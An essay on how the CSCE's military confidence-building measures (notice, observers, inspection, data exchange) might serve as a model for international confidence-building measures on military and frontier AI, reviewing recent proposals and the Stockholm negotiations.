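# The CSCE's military confidence-building measures as a model for AI

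## What confidence-building measures are, and what the CSCE agreed

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed step by which a state gives a rival information about its own activities, so that the rival does not misread them. A government might announce an army exercise some weeks ahead, or invite foreign officers to watch it. The best-known CBMs came out of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a negotiation that opened in 1973 and brought together the members of the two Cold War alliances and Europe's neutral states. By 1990 it had produced three agreements on military activities in Europe, each more demanding than the one before. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) notes that academics, policymakers and private companies have recommended CBMs for military AI, and argues that states should draw on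 the Vienna Document 2011, the current version of the third CSCE agreement, when they write them.

### Why exercises were a problem

NATO, led by the United States, and the Warsaw Pact, led by the Soviet Union, both held exercises with tens of thousands of troops. An army gathering for an exercise looks much like an army gathering for an invasion, and it can quickly switch from one to the other. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, explains in an article for the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, that governments feared a rival might use a regular large exercise to launch a surprise attack or to prepare a big offensive at short notice. The fear was reasonable. *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* (Kosaka, 2026) cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a demonstration that manoeuvres can cover an attack.

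A government could also use an exercise to coerce another country without attacking it. In 1981, while Polish reformers were threatening to topple their pro-Soviet government, the Soviet Union staged large exercises near Poland's borders. In *East–West Confidence-Building*, Darilek calls this an obvious attempt at intimidation. Poland was a member of the Warsaw Pact, so the danger existed within a bloc as well as between the two blocs.

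War could also start by mistake. A government that sees troops massing across a border, and doesn't know why, may prepare for a war that nobody intended. The participating governments wrote in the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) that they wanted their measures to help in "reducing the dangers of armed conflict and of misunderstanding or miscalculation" of military activities, particularly where states "lack clear and timely information" about them.

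Darilek reasons that secrecy makes states suspicious of each other. If a government tells its neighbours what its army is about to do, they have less reason for suspicion, and one of them is less likely to misjudge the situation and start a war. A CBM of this kind doesn't require anyone to give up weapons, whereas arms control in the usual sense caps or cuts forces. A state could follow the CSCE's first rules fully and keep every division it had. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes "hard" arms control, which deals with the size and composition of forces, from a "soft" kind, which deals with what those forces are doing and why.

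Critics pointed out early on that a government could announce an exercise, even invite observers to it, and then attack under cover of the resulting calm. Darilek concedes that the first measures did not solve this problem. The CSCE states never agreed on a definition of a CBM, but one that Lachowski describes as often cited calls confidence building "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". Notices were easy to send, but the CSCE took another eleven years to make them credible.

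The idea was older than the conference. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. Kosaka traces the first use of the term "confidence-building measures" to this proposal, which Moscow denounced as a licence for espionage. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, they set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow.

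### Thirty-five states and no votes

The United States, Canada and every European country except Albania signed the Final Act, 35 states in all. They included the Soviet Union, San Marino and the Holy See. Under the rules of procedure in the CSCE's *Final Recommendations of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), all of them took part as sovereign equals and outside their military alliances, and they made decisions by consensus. The rules define consensus as the absence of any objection that a representative puts forward as an obstacle to the decision.

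Under that definition, a proposal could be adopted even if some governments were lukewarm about it, because they only had to refrain from blocking it. But any single state could block a proposal, so a measure that one major power found intolerable had no chance of adoption.

CBMs were at first a small part of the CSCE's security "basket", one of three into which the conference sorted its work. The other two covered economic and scientific co-operation and humanitarian matters. Lachowski remarks that CBMs were included partly to justify the word "security" in the conference's title. Neither superpower much wanted them. The two alliances were discussing force cuts separately in Vienna, and the neutral and non-aligned states, which had no seat there, insisted on having something military to discuss in the CSCE. The CBMs did rather better than the Vienna talks, which went on for sixteen years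 and, as Kosaka notes, yielded no results.

On 1 January 1995 the CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), with permanent staff and headquarters. The governments stated that the new name did not change their commitments. The OSCE now has 57 participating states.

### The three documents

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 introduced advance notice of major military manoeuvres. Governments were to tell all the other participating states the purpose, forces, area and expected dates. The Act's other measures were mostly voluntary. States could choose whether to announce smaller manoeuvres and large troop movements, and whether to invite observers and on what conditions. The Soviet Union had to give notice only of manoeuvres in a strip of land along its European frontiers. The Act provided no way to check whether states complied.

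The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification and the first restrictions on military exercises. A follow-up meeting in Madrid had decided in 1983 that the next set of measures must be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to the whole of Europe as far as the Urals. Measures of this stricter type are called confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). Their text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), requires governments to invite observers to their larger exercises and to circulate a calendar of the coming year's activities. It also contains constraining provisions, which forbid very large exercises unless the state announced them one or two years ahead. These come closest to arms control, but they restrict only what an army may do without warning,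 not its size. A state that doubts another's compliance may also demand to inspect its territory, and the other state must accept such inspections up to an annual quota. This gave the critics of 1975 at least a partial answer, since a government that turned inspectors away would alarm its neighbours.

The Vienna Document extended the CSCE's measures from individual exercises to the armed forces themselves. The first version, the CSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), keeps the Stockholm rules and adds a yearly exchange of data on how each state organises its forces, where the units are, how many people and major weapons they have, what new weapons the state plans to deploy and how much it intends to spend. It also adds a procedure for states to ask each other about unusual troop activity, a list of contact points for dangerous military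 incidents, and visits to air bases. A state that knows what is normal for its neighbour's forces has a better chance of noticing unusual activity.

The participating states reissued the Vienna Document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 2011 version came with a procedure for updating it every five years (OSCE, 2011), but no update has followed. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), Germany and 33 co-sponsors proposed a modernised text in 2019, and Russia rejected it. Russia stopped applying the existing document in 2022. Many of the other states still apply it among themselves.

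Writers use the abbreviations CBM and CSBM inconsistently. Richter calls even the 1975 measures CSBMs, while Kosaka uses CBM throughout. It is clearest to use CBM for all confidence-building measures and CSBM only for the stricter kind that began at Stockholm.

### Politically binding, legally binding, voluntary

None of the three documents is a treaty. The Final Act's commitments were political and moral, and its signatories wrote into it that the text was "not eligible" for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter. That article requires UN members to register their treaties and international agreements with the Secretariat. Before signing, President Ford said that the document was "neither a treaty nor is it legally binding on any participating state" (quoted in Sapiro 1995, *Changing the CSCE into the OSCE*).

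If a government breaks a politically binding commitment, the others can say that it has gone back on its word and hold that against it in the next negotiation, but they cannot enforce the commitment in law. The OSCE's *Status under international law* maintains that such commitments carry an authority "arguably as strong as any legal statute" because they were signed at the highest level. The OSCE is describing its own rules, however, and Russia's exit in 2022 weakens the claim. Legal form has not been a reliable protection either, since the legally binding Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was also breaking down when Richter wrote.

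There is a practical case for the weaker form. Sapiro, then a lawyer at the US State Department, thought that legally binding texts might take the participating states longer to agree on and might be less ambitious. This is plausible, since any of the 35 governments could block an agreement. The drawback is that the arrangement depends on governments continuing to find it worthwhile.

The first notification measure was weaker than the document that contained it, which was itself only politically binding. The signatories recorded in the preamble to the CBM section that this measure, "deriving from political decision rests upon a voluntary basis". Lachowski calls this "double voluntariness" and attributes it to Soviet reluctance. Some later accounts overlook it. Kosaka describes notice of major manoeuvres as the one mandatory measure of 1975, and Richter writes of a provision "requiring" it.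 Their reading is understandable, because the operative sentences use "will" for major manoeuvres ("Notification will be given") and only "may" for smaller ones, but both undertakings were voluntary. The states first called their measures "politically binding" in the Stockholm Document, with effect from 1 January 1987.

### What rivals cannot see of each other's AI work

The CSCE's rules count troops, tanks and aircraft, but proposals for AI need other units. An AI model is a program that has acquired its abilities from large amounts of data, in a process called training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Rule-makers often use it as a threshold, roughly as the CSCE used troop numbers, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can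 do. An AI agent is a system in which a model works towards a goal over many steps, running programs or operating websites, with little human supervision.

Governments could observe much of each other's military activity before they agreed to announce any of it. The Stockholm Document acknowledges a role for "national technical means", a state's own ways of watching from outside, such as satellites. An analyst can count tanks in a satellite photograph, and can also find a large data centre and roughly estimate its computing capacity from the size of the building and its power supply. The photograph will not show whether the machines are training a new frontier model or running an old one for customers. It also will not show how capable the new model is, what its developer found when testing it for dangerous behaviour, whether the armed forces have a copy, or how many agents are already at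 work inside the company. A finished model is a set of files, so deploying it requires no road transport that a satellite could photograph.

With AI, a government may also lack the information it would need to share with a rival. Defence ministries in 1975 knew their own exercise programmes, but where private companies build the frontier models, a government may know about the next training run only what the law requires the company to report or what the company chooses to tell it.

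Governments are not eager to fill these gaps either. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, expects that states with advanced military AI will not admit its flaws to an adversary, since that would reveal weaknesses in their forces. Even a willing state would have trouble proving its claims, because it is very unclear how to test whether such a system behaves as its designers intended. The paper's solution is to apply the measures to the hardware rather than the software. If a state sends drones with AI navigation to patrol a border, the neighbour may care less about how well the navigation works than about why the drones are there, which the Vienna Document's methods can address.

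This argument is persuasive for drones, but Miotto limits it to narrow AI, meaning programs for a single task such as recognising images or steering a vehicle, and to the kinds of weapon the Vienna Document already covers. It is harder to apply to frontier models, because they run in data centres that can serve a bank one month and an intelligence agency the next, and a single model may serve both. A rival who knows exactly how many chips a data centre contains still knows very little about what they are used for.

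## Choosing which measures to adapt for AI

The first proposals to use CBMs for AI concerned weapons, not frontier models. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney asked how governments could reduce the risks of competing to put AI into their armed forces, and suggested the Cold War's information-sharing arrangements as a model. They argued that until a new military technology has been used in combat, nobody can be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war, and that talks between rivals might help governments learn this before a crisis. But after studying the conditions that produced the early CBMs, they concluded that such measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them.

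People who have tried since 2020 to adapt confidence-building measures for AI have made very different choices about which measures to keep and how to change them, and most took little from the CSCE itself.

### The proposals

Horowitz next wrote *AI and International Stability* (2021) with Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They offer thirteen ideas for discussion without advocating any of them. Several would require almost nothing from a government, such as unofficial talks between academics or public statements that military AI needs thorough testing. A few would restrict what armed forces do, for example by keeping autonomous systems (machines that operate for some time without a human in control) out of disputed areas, or by guaranteeing that only a human can order a nuclear launch.

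The most detailed idea is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would agree how their autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet another country's forces, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and have their officers consult when questions arise. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies. That agreement was bilateral and three years older than the Final Act. CNAS notes that Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of China's People's Liberation Army used the same example in February 2020 to argue for US-Chinese CBMs that would cover military AI. Horowitz was still recommending such an agreement in 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

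Outsiders cannot see how a drone has been programmed, but they can judge whether its owner is keeping rules of this sort by watching where it flies and whether it fires first. This advantage over inspecting software does not extend to a frontier model in a data centre.

General-purpose models came into the discussion in 2023, when OpenAI and a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on CBMs for "foundation models", meaning models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list seven measures and are frank about their weaknesses:

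- Crisis hotlines, on which governments could ask whether a person or a machine caused an incident. They are useless if one side doesn't answer.
- Incident sharing, probably through a common database. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident, or why a developer would want to report one.
- Model cards, system cards and transparency reports, which describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of tests. Outsiders can rarely check them, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do.
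- Content provenance and watermarks, which mark text or pictures as the work of AI. They might have helped in March 2022, when a forged video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender. Ordinary image compression can strip some watermarks out.
- Collaborative red teaming, in which people from several organisations probe a model for dangerous abilities.
- Table-top exercises, in which officials or experts from rival states talk through an imaginary crisis.
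- Shared datasets and evaluations, above all collections of requests that a model ought to refuse. These cover only dangers that somebody has already discovered, and US arms-export rules restrict some of the contents.

The workshop took its headings from a United Nations list of military CBMs, but at least one of its measures, watermarks, has no counterpart in the CSCE documents. The workshop's list also differs from the CSCE's in that companies could carry out much of it without waiting for governments, which suits an industry where private firms build the models. However, every author named in the proceedings worked for an American or European institution, although some participants stayed anonymous. Rivals had negotiated the CSCE's measures, and nobody knows how much of the workshop's list would remain after similar negotiations.

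In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2022) of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) proposed mapping the risks first and then looking for measures to fit them. The map, published in October 2023, separates risks inherent in the technology, such as safety failures, from risks to international security, such as miscalculation and escalation. For a second report, subtitled *A Multilateral Perspective* (2024), Puscas had government delegates from all the UN's regional groups score ten possible measures from 1 to 4, separately for political acceptability and likely impact.

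The delegates rated a public commitment to write a national AI strategy as the most acceptable measure, with an average score of 3.7, but gave it only 3.3 for impact. Agreed principles for particular high-risk uses of AI, perhaps in a politically binding text, scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. Talks between armed forces about scenarios that might escalate scored well on both, with 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. A new UN expert group on CBMs for AI scored lowest on both, with 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact.

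These differences are small, and Puscas presents them only as illustrative. A bigger limitation is that the ten measures the delegates scored do not include advance notice, invitations to observers or inspections, the measures that made the CSCE's rules credible. A drafter therefore cannot tell from the survey whether states would refuse them.

*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025), a paper for a European network of think tanks, draws on the European Union's AI Act of 2024 rather than on the CSCE. It takes four priorities from the Act for talks on military AI: turning general principles into workable rules, concentrating on risks, involving companies and other outsiders, and investing in an oversight body. Romansky argues that rules for civilian AI can inform rules for military AI because armed forces buy much of the same AI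 as civilians do. This is a fair point about the technology, but the Act is law among partners who share courts, and the rivals who need CBMs have no such shared legal system. The European Commission's original proposal for the Act also excluded systems that serve only military purposes (Puscas, 2022).

Romansky also borrows a distinction that helps sort the proposals. Capability-based measures, such as data exchanges and verification, deal with physical and technical matters, while behaviour-based measures, such as hotlines and regular talks, keep rivals in contact. Most of the measures analysts have proposed for AI are behaviour-based. The table below pairs the CSCE's main measures with the closest AI proposals, including Miotto's.

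| CSCE measure | Closest AI proposal | Proposer | Taken from the CSCE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of plans and budgets | Exchange of military AI budgets, research plans and doctrines | Miotto | Yes |
| Advance notice of exercises | Information on autonomous systems bound for disputed areas | CNAS | No, from the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| Observers at exercises | Joint red teaming of models | Shoker and colleagues | No |
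| Demonstrations of new weapons | Demonstrations of weapons that use AI | Miotto | Yes |
| Contact points for dangerous incidents | Hotlines and shared incident records | Shoker and colleagues; Miotto | Only by Miotto |
| Constraining provisions | Areas closed to autonomous systems | CNAS | No |
| Inspection on request | None | | |

### Why analysts look to the CSCE

The CSCE is a useful model for AI first because its members did not trust each other. Analysts disagree about whether CBMs need trust to work. Shoker and colleagues think CBMs are especially useful where trust is low, because they can start small. Miotto holds that states can negotiate them effectively only once they have some trust, and therefore expects little progress while Russia's war in Ukraine lasts. The Final Act counts against Miotto's view, since the two blocs signed it as armed rivals. According to CNAS, the superpowers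 did share an interest in making sure that any war between them would be deliberate and not accidental. An AI measure needs a similar shared interest more than it needs goodwill, because a government that wants its rival to be uncertain about its AI will not sign even if the talks are cordial.

CBMs also need not limit a country's development or use of AI, as Puscas observes. This matters because governments are very reluctant to limit themselves without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. However, sharing information about AI can improve the recipient's AI, whereas announcing a manoeuvre under the CSCE did not improve a neighbour's army. CNAS raises this problem for several of its own proposals. If states teach each other how to test military AI, accidents should become rarer, but an adversary's weapons will also become more reliable, and a government may prefer them unreliable.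 Shoker and colleagues reply that safety research and performance research are separate enough for developers to share the first and keep the second private. That may be true of a list of requests a model should refuse, but the argument seems much weaker for weapons testing, because making a weapon safer very often improves its performance too.

The third attraction is that the CSCE needed no treaty. States can agree on voluntary measures with less bargaining, and they risk less of their reputation if the measures go wrong. They can also revise the measures quickly, which is important for a technology that changes every few months. But governments have to actually make those revisions. Puscas reports repeated complaints that science might overtake the yearly CBM forms used under the Biological Weapons Convention. Voluntary measures are also easier to abandon. Shoker and colleagues count it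 as an advantage that states can discard a CBM, but this also made it easier for Russia to do so in 2022.

Finally, the CSCE's measures grew from voluntary notices into politically binding rules with inspections, but they never became legally binding. They are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda, which generalises from cases like this and describes CBMs as a possible "baseline for the pursuit of legally binding measures". Not every government wants CBMs to lead to stronger rules. Puscas found that in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, some states insist that CBMs must not replace a treaty, while others regard them as a goal in themselves. A state in the second group may accept a voluntary measure because it hopes that nothing stronger will follow.

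The comparison is also weaker when the only intended parties are the United States and China. In the CSCE, the neutral and non-aligned countries pressed for military measures, and a bilateral negotiation has no third countries to do this. Some delegates at UNIDIR's workshop favoured regional or bilateral talks because these had produced results in other fields. Others feared that small groups would settle on local standards that nobody could later extend to the rest of the world. The role of the neutral and non-aligned countries in the CSCE gives the second view some support, although the delegates did not mention it.

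### What Miotto takes from the Vienna Document

Miotto is the only one of these writers who goes through a CSCE text and decides what to keep. Miotto first sorts existing proposals into measures that address faults in AI software, such as system cards and watermarks, and measures that address relations between states, such as hotlines and unofficial talks. Rivals will probably refuse the software measures because of the secrecy and technical uncertainty that apply to military AI in general. Miotto also cites research on cyber operations suggesting that states are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises unless they are like-minded partners. The useful provisions of the Vienna Document are therefore those that require no access to software, which Miotto finds in three chapters.

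The chapter on defence planning obliges states to tell each other their medium- and long-term intentions for the size, training and equipment of their forces, along with the doctrines and budgets behind them. This information includes estimates of research and development spending, where a state has them. Miotto proposes that governments voluntarily add what they plan to spend on military AI, which weapons will contain it and how their doctrines provide for its use. Other states could ask for clarification, and senior officers could discuss the answers at the OSCE's existing seminar on military doctrine.

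Miotto takes the rules on hazardous military incidents from the chapter on risk reduction and adds a shared record of incidents involving AI. The record would list where each incident happened, what kind of weapon was involved and what went wrong, and states could send the reports over the OSCE's existing communications network. Miotto also takes demonstrations of new weapons from the chapter on contacts. A state could use one to show, for instance, how an armoured vehicle steers itself, while keeping the software secret. Governments outside the OSCE could build similar arrangements.

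This selection omits the measures Stockholm is best known for, compulsory invitations to observers and inspection on request. Miotto rules out inspecting software for two reasons, one political (secrecy) and one technical (the lack of a reliable method). The political reason may well not last, since Moscow denounced aerial inspection in 1955 but accepted inspectors in 1986. A change of government or the end of a war would not remove the technical reason, so it is the better ground for leaving software inspection out of a first agreement.

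The technical reason does not apply to observing exercises. Observers at a manoeuvre look at troops and vehicles, and can look at drones in the same way without reading any code. Elsewhere, Miotto recommends this same shift from software to hardware, but dismisses the Vienna Document's chapter on observation in a single sentence, saying that states would probably find it "particularly sensitive and intrusive". States have been inviting observers to large exercises under the Vienna Document and its predecessor since the 1980s. Anyone who wants to exclude exercises from that practice because they involve AI would have to explain what observers might learn that they do not learn already. The comparison with cyber exercises does not help, because software is all there is to observe in those.

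Miotto also omits the Vienna Document's procedure for questioning a neighbour about unusual troop activity, although it would not require states to open buildings or reveal code. The procedure does depend on a state noticing that something is unusual. That is feasible for drones at a border, but few governments know what a rival's normal activity looks like for AI in general, which is a good reason to begin with the exchange of plans and budgets.

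Nearly all the remaining measures on Miotto's list depend on what a state chooses to disclose. The state writes its own budget estimates, explains its own accidents and stages its own demonstrations. Other governments may ask questions, but they have no right to inspect. Another difficulty is that companies carry out much of the relevant research, as Romansky emphasises, so a defence ministry could report its AI spending honestly and still leave out most of what its forces will soon be able to buy.

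The CSCE also began without any means of checking compliance, which supports Miotto's approach. But inspections came only after the Madrid meeting instructed negotiators to make the next measures verifiable. A government that adopts Miotto's list as a first step should get a similar instruction, with a date, into the text while the other side still wants an agreement.

### The OSCE's sixteen cyber measures

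The OSCE has already tried to apply its methods to software. In December 2013 and March 2016, its participating states adopted sixteen voluntary CBMs for information and communication technology, meant to reduce the risk that a cyber incident leads to conflict. The drafters worked in the same organisation that oversees the Vienna Document, so their choices show what diplomats thought would transfer.

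The cyber measures kept the CSCE's information exchange and regular meetings. Puscas summarises them in a survey of CBMs from several fields. States voluntarily share information about their national cyber organisation, strategies and programmes. Each state names a contact point, and national experts meet at least three times a year. States also consult each other to prevent misunderstandings, and they encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), along with any known remedies.

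Puscas lists no OSCE cyber measure under advance notification, visits or constraints. The survey does not aim to be complete, but it shows clearly enough that the OSCE did not carry over to cyber the part of the Vienna Document that lets a state check its neighbour's statements. This is unsurprising, because there is no agreed way to count cyber weapons as inspectors count tanks, and a state that displays a cyber weapon helps its rivals defend against it. Puscas concludes that because outsiders can observe so little in this field, multilateral arrangements rest on what states report about themselves.

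It is uncertain how well this has worked. Miotto, an OSCE official, calls the set "an existing successful model", but the evidence for this is that states adopted it. Adoption is an achievement in an organisation that works by consensus, but it doesn't show how often anyone sends a report or calls a contact point. Delegates at the 2024 UNIDIR workshop also thought that cyber CBMs had worked well at the regional level, but this is only an impression, albeit from people in a position to know. CNAS is more pessimistic about cyber diplomacy as a whole. It blames the lack of agreed definitions and some countries' wish to avoid limits on their behaviour, and doubts that the United States, China and Russia have clearly shared interests in cyberspace.

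Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that unchecked reporting can go wrong. According to Puscas, states have submitted its CBM forms rarely and inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the larger problem. Even honest governments make mistakes when they are short of time or their agencies fail to co-ordinate. A form that contradicts public information can make other states more suspicious than a missing form would.

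The CSCE's measures went from voluntary to binding in eleven years, but the cyber measures have stayed voluntary. In 2025, twelve years after the first cyber decision, Miotto still counted sixteen measures and described them as voluntary. Research that Miotto cites suggests why this might not change. Rivals will probably exchange doctrines and descriptions of their cyber forces, while like-minded states are open to announcing cyber exercises and inviting observers to them. The states most willing to accept the stricter measures are thus the ones that least need reassurance. An AI agreement among allies could easily likewise contain impressive provisions that bind no rival.

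The OSCE's cyber measure on terminology would transfer to AI with almost no change. In 2013 the participating states acknowledged that they might misunderstand each other because they had no agreed vocabulary. Each agreed to circulate, voluntarily, a list of its own terms with explanations, and they left a common glossary for later. Governments differ at least as much over "autonomous", "frontier model" and "AI incident", and Romansky blames fruitless arguments about definitions for part of the deadlock over military AI. Exchanging national glossaries would reveal no secrets, and it would show the drafters of any stricter measure where governments use the same word for different things.

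## Statements of principle or concrete measures

After choosing a subject for a measure, drafters must decide what kind of promise governments will make about it. Governments can declare a principle, for instance that they will not attack each other, or agree on a procedure, such as sending a notice 42 days before a large exercise. At the Stockholm conference, which met from January 1984 to September 1986, the two alliances argued about which kind to adopt for some eighteen months before they wrote a text that contains both. The United States and China have so far agreed mostly on principles for AI.

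Kosaka traces the disagreement to the 1950s. Western governments wanted to make armies easier to observe, as in Eisenhower's proposal for reconnaissance flights. The Soviet bloc preferred legal or political restraints, as when the Polish foreign minister Adam Rapacki proposed a zone without nuclear weapons in Central Europe in 1957. Historians call the Western approach "military-technical" and the Soviet bloc's "political-declaratory". The labels are rough, since Rapacki's plan also provided for control posts to check compliance.

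### The four tests of the Madrid mandate

The Stockholm conference grew out of a French proposal of January 1978. France suggested that the 35 states meet to deal first with confidence-building and then with conventional disarmament, across Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. The states settled the conference's terms at their follow-up meeting in Madrid, which lasted from November 1980 to September 1983. The CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Madrid Meeting* (1983) required the new measures to be "of military significance and politically binding", to carry "adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content", and to cover the whole of Europe.

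The document defines none of this. Robert Barry, who led the US delegation from 1985, gave the American reading in answers to questions from Congress, published in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986). Asked which provisions were militarily significant, he named the package as a whole, and above all the yearly calendar of exercises and the right to inspect. Together these let a government tell routine activity from unusual activity, and inspect if it had doubts. On this reading, a measure with an important subject is still not significant unless it could change a general staff's view of whether an attack is coming.

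Barry saw two remedies if a government broke a politically binding promise. The other governments could inspect, and they could suspend their own obligations.

The wording on verification allows different methods for different promises. Checking the size of an exercise takes inspectors, but a government can check a promise to answer a telephone by calling. The United States also had satellites, but inspection was the only method available to all 35 states. Barry admitted that a determined government could deceive inspectors too, though a pattern of deception would probably become evident and harm the government politically.

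The test of coverage removed the Final Act's frontier strip, which reached only 250 kilometres into Soviet territory. In September 1981 the Soviet Union held the Zapad-81 exercise, with about 100,000 troops, without giving notice. When the United States complained, the Soviet Union answered that the exercise had taken place outside the strip. That answer would no longer work under the Madrid terms. The same terms also protected NATO, because they covered activities at sea and in the air only when these were part of an activity on land. NATO relied on this wording to refuse Soviet requests for notice of independent naval and air exercises. The scope of an AI measure will likewise determine which side has more to disclose.

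The mandate left the argument about declarations unsettled. Its call for "new, effective and concrete actions" suited NATO, but the purpose of those actions was to give effect to "the duty of States to refrain from the threat or use of force", which suited the Soviet Union.

### How the Stockholm talks ended with both

The conference opened on 17 January 1984. The Soviet Union had just walked out of the nuclear talks in Geneva over NATO's new missiles, and no other East-West arms negotiation was still running. Seven days later NATO tabled six measures, which the U.S. Department of State lists:

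- information on the organisation and location of forces
- yearly forecasts of exercises
- 45 days' notice of each exercise, at much lower thresholds than in 1975
- observers at every exercise that required notice
- on-site inspection
- better communications between governments.

The Soviet package arrived on 8 May. According to *The Helsinki Process*, an American history of the CSCE, it also had six parts. Five were a treaty on the non-use of force, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a ban on chemical weapons in Europe, nuclear-weapon-free zones, and lower military spending. The sixth was an unspecified improvement of the 1975 measures.

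NATO had three objections. First, a new treaty would repeat an existing duty. NATO's foreign ministers had already said, in reply to an earlier Soviet proposal, that the UN Charter and the Final Act obliged every state not to use force, as a British minister reminded Parliament (Hansard, 1984). Second, the Western allies considered several of the proposals to be outside the mandate. Third, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would have applied to every state but restricted NATO far more than the Warsaw Pact, because NATO planned to use them first if it could not otherwise stop a conventional attack.

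NATO's measures also favored its own side. Western armies had been naming the divisions in their exercises since 1975, so they had less secrecy to give up than the Soviet Union, whose delegates accused NATO of wanting to spy. For most of the first year, the delegations could not even agree on how to set up working groups. Hansard records the British minister Richard Luce telling Parliament in November 1984 that the Eastern delegations seemed unready to discuss details of their own declaratory proposals, let alone NATO's.

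A trade resolved the disagreement. In early 1984 the neutral and non-aligned states suggested that progress on exchanging military information could create the conditions for reaffirming the non-use of force. The press report *'Nonuse of Force' Offered to NATO* quotes James Goodby, Barry's predecessor, telling reporters that such a statement might be a factor later but that nobody would want to "offer it upon a plate". In June President Reagan said publicly in Dublin that the United States would discuss the Soviet principle if the Soviet Union would negotiate measures that gave it concrete meaning. The Soviet Union did not take up the offer at first, and Reagan repeated it in May 1985.

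By the autumn of 1985, with Mikhail Gorbachev in power, Soviet delegates were pressing only one of their declaratory proposals, the non-use of force. They had also made their proposed procedures more specific, calling for 30 days' notice of ground manoeuvres with more than 20,000 troops. In October Gorbachev accepted the exchange of yearly plans. A month later he and Ronald Reagan met in Geneva and endorsed both confidence-building measures and the non-use principle. The Soviet Union accepted inspection in August 1986, after which the numbers still had to be negotiated.

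The main dispute of the last days was over how large an exercise must be before a state has to announce it and invite observers. A lower threshold would reveal more exercises. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that NATO accepted higher figures than it wanted, while the Soviet side lowered its own slightly. They settled on 13,000 troops or 300 tanks for notice and 17,000 troops for observers. Western experts expected the Warsaw Pact to announce about 80 exercises a year under these rules, with perhaps 10 to 15 open to observers. NATO's military advisers thought the compromise did little harm. The negotiators could finish in a weekend because they disagreed about a number and each side could move part of the way, whereas NATO could not have accepted part of a pledge on nuclear first use.

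The conference had to end on 19 September. That evening the delegates agreed to stop the clock in the hall, and they negotiated through the weekend. They adopted the document on 22 September but dated it 19 September. Klaus Citron, the head of the West German delegation, remarked that nothing helps so much as a deadline.

Paragraphs 9 to 27 of the Stockholm Document contain the declaration the Soviet Union had asked for, and the rest sets out procedures. Barry boasted to Congress that the West had "steal[ed] the content" of the declaration, and that the Eastern side lost interest as this went on. The text supports his claim about the content, though a negotiator reporting home has every reason to claim a win. The declaration ties security to human rights and condemns terrorism. The signatories also promise to refrain from force against any state, including their own allies. This contradicted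 the Brezhnev doctrine, under which Moscow claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. The clause mattered to a country like Romania, which had tabled its own proposals at Stockholm and, according to *The Helsinki Process*, feared its allies as much as it feared a war between the blocs.

The declaration has more legal weight than the procedures. Paragraph 16 describes a breach of the duty not to use force as a violation of international law, while the duty to give notice is only politically binding. Yet Barry, who told Congress of "great skepticism about the generalities", expected more from the procedures because a government could monitor compliance and insist on it.

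### What governments have declared about AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. It lists practices that armed forces should follow, such as legal reviews, rigorous testing and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than forty governments had endorsed it by the end of November, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out.

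American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also fault the make-up of the delegations and recommend that each side pair senior officials with technical experts.

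Singer's account suggests that the two governments had not agreed what the Geneva talks were for, which would be harder to fix than a poor guest list. The CSCE states had the same difficulty, and they spent almost three years in Madrid writing terms of reference before the Stockholm conference began. Even then the Soviet Union made proposals that NATO considered out of order, but NATO could cite an agreed text against them. Neither delegation at Geneva had such a text to cite against the other's agenda.

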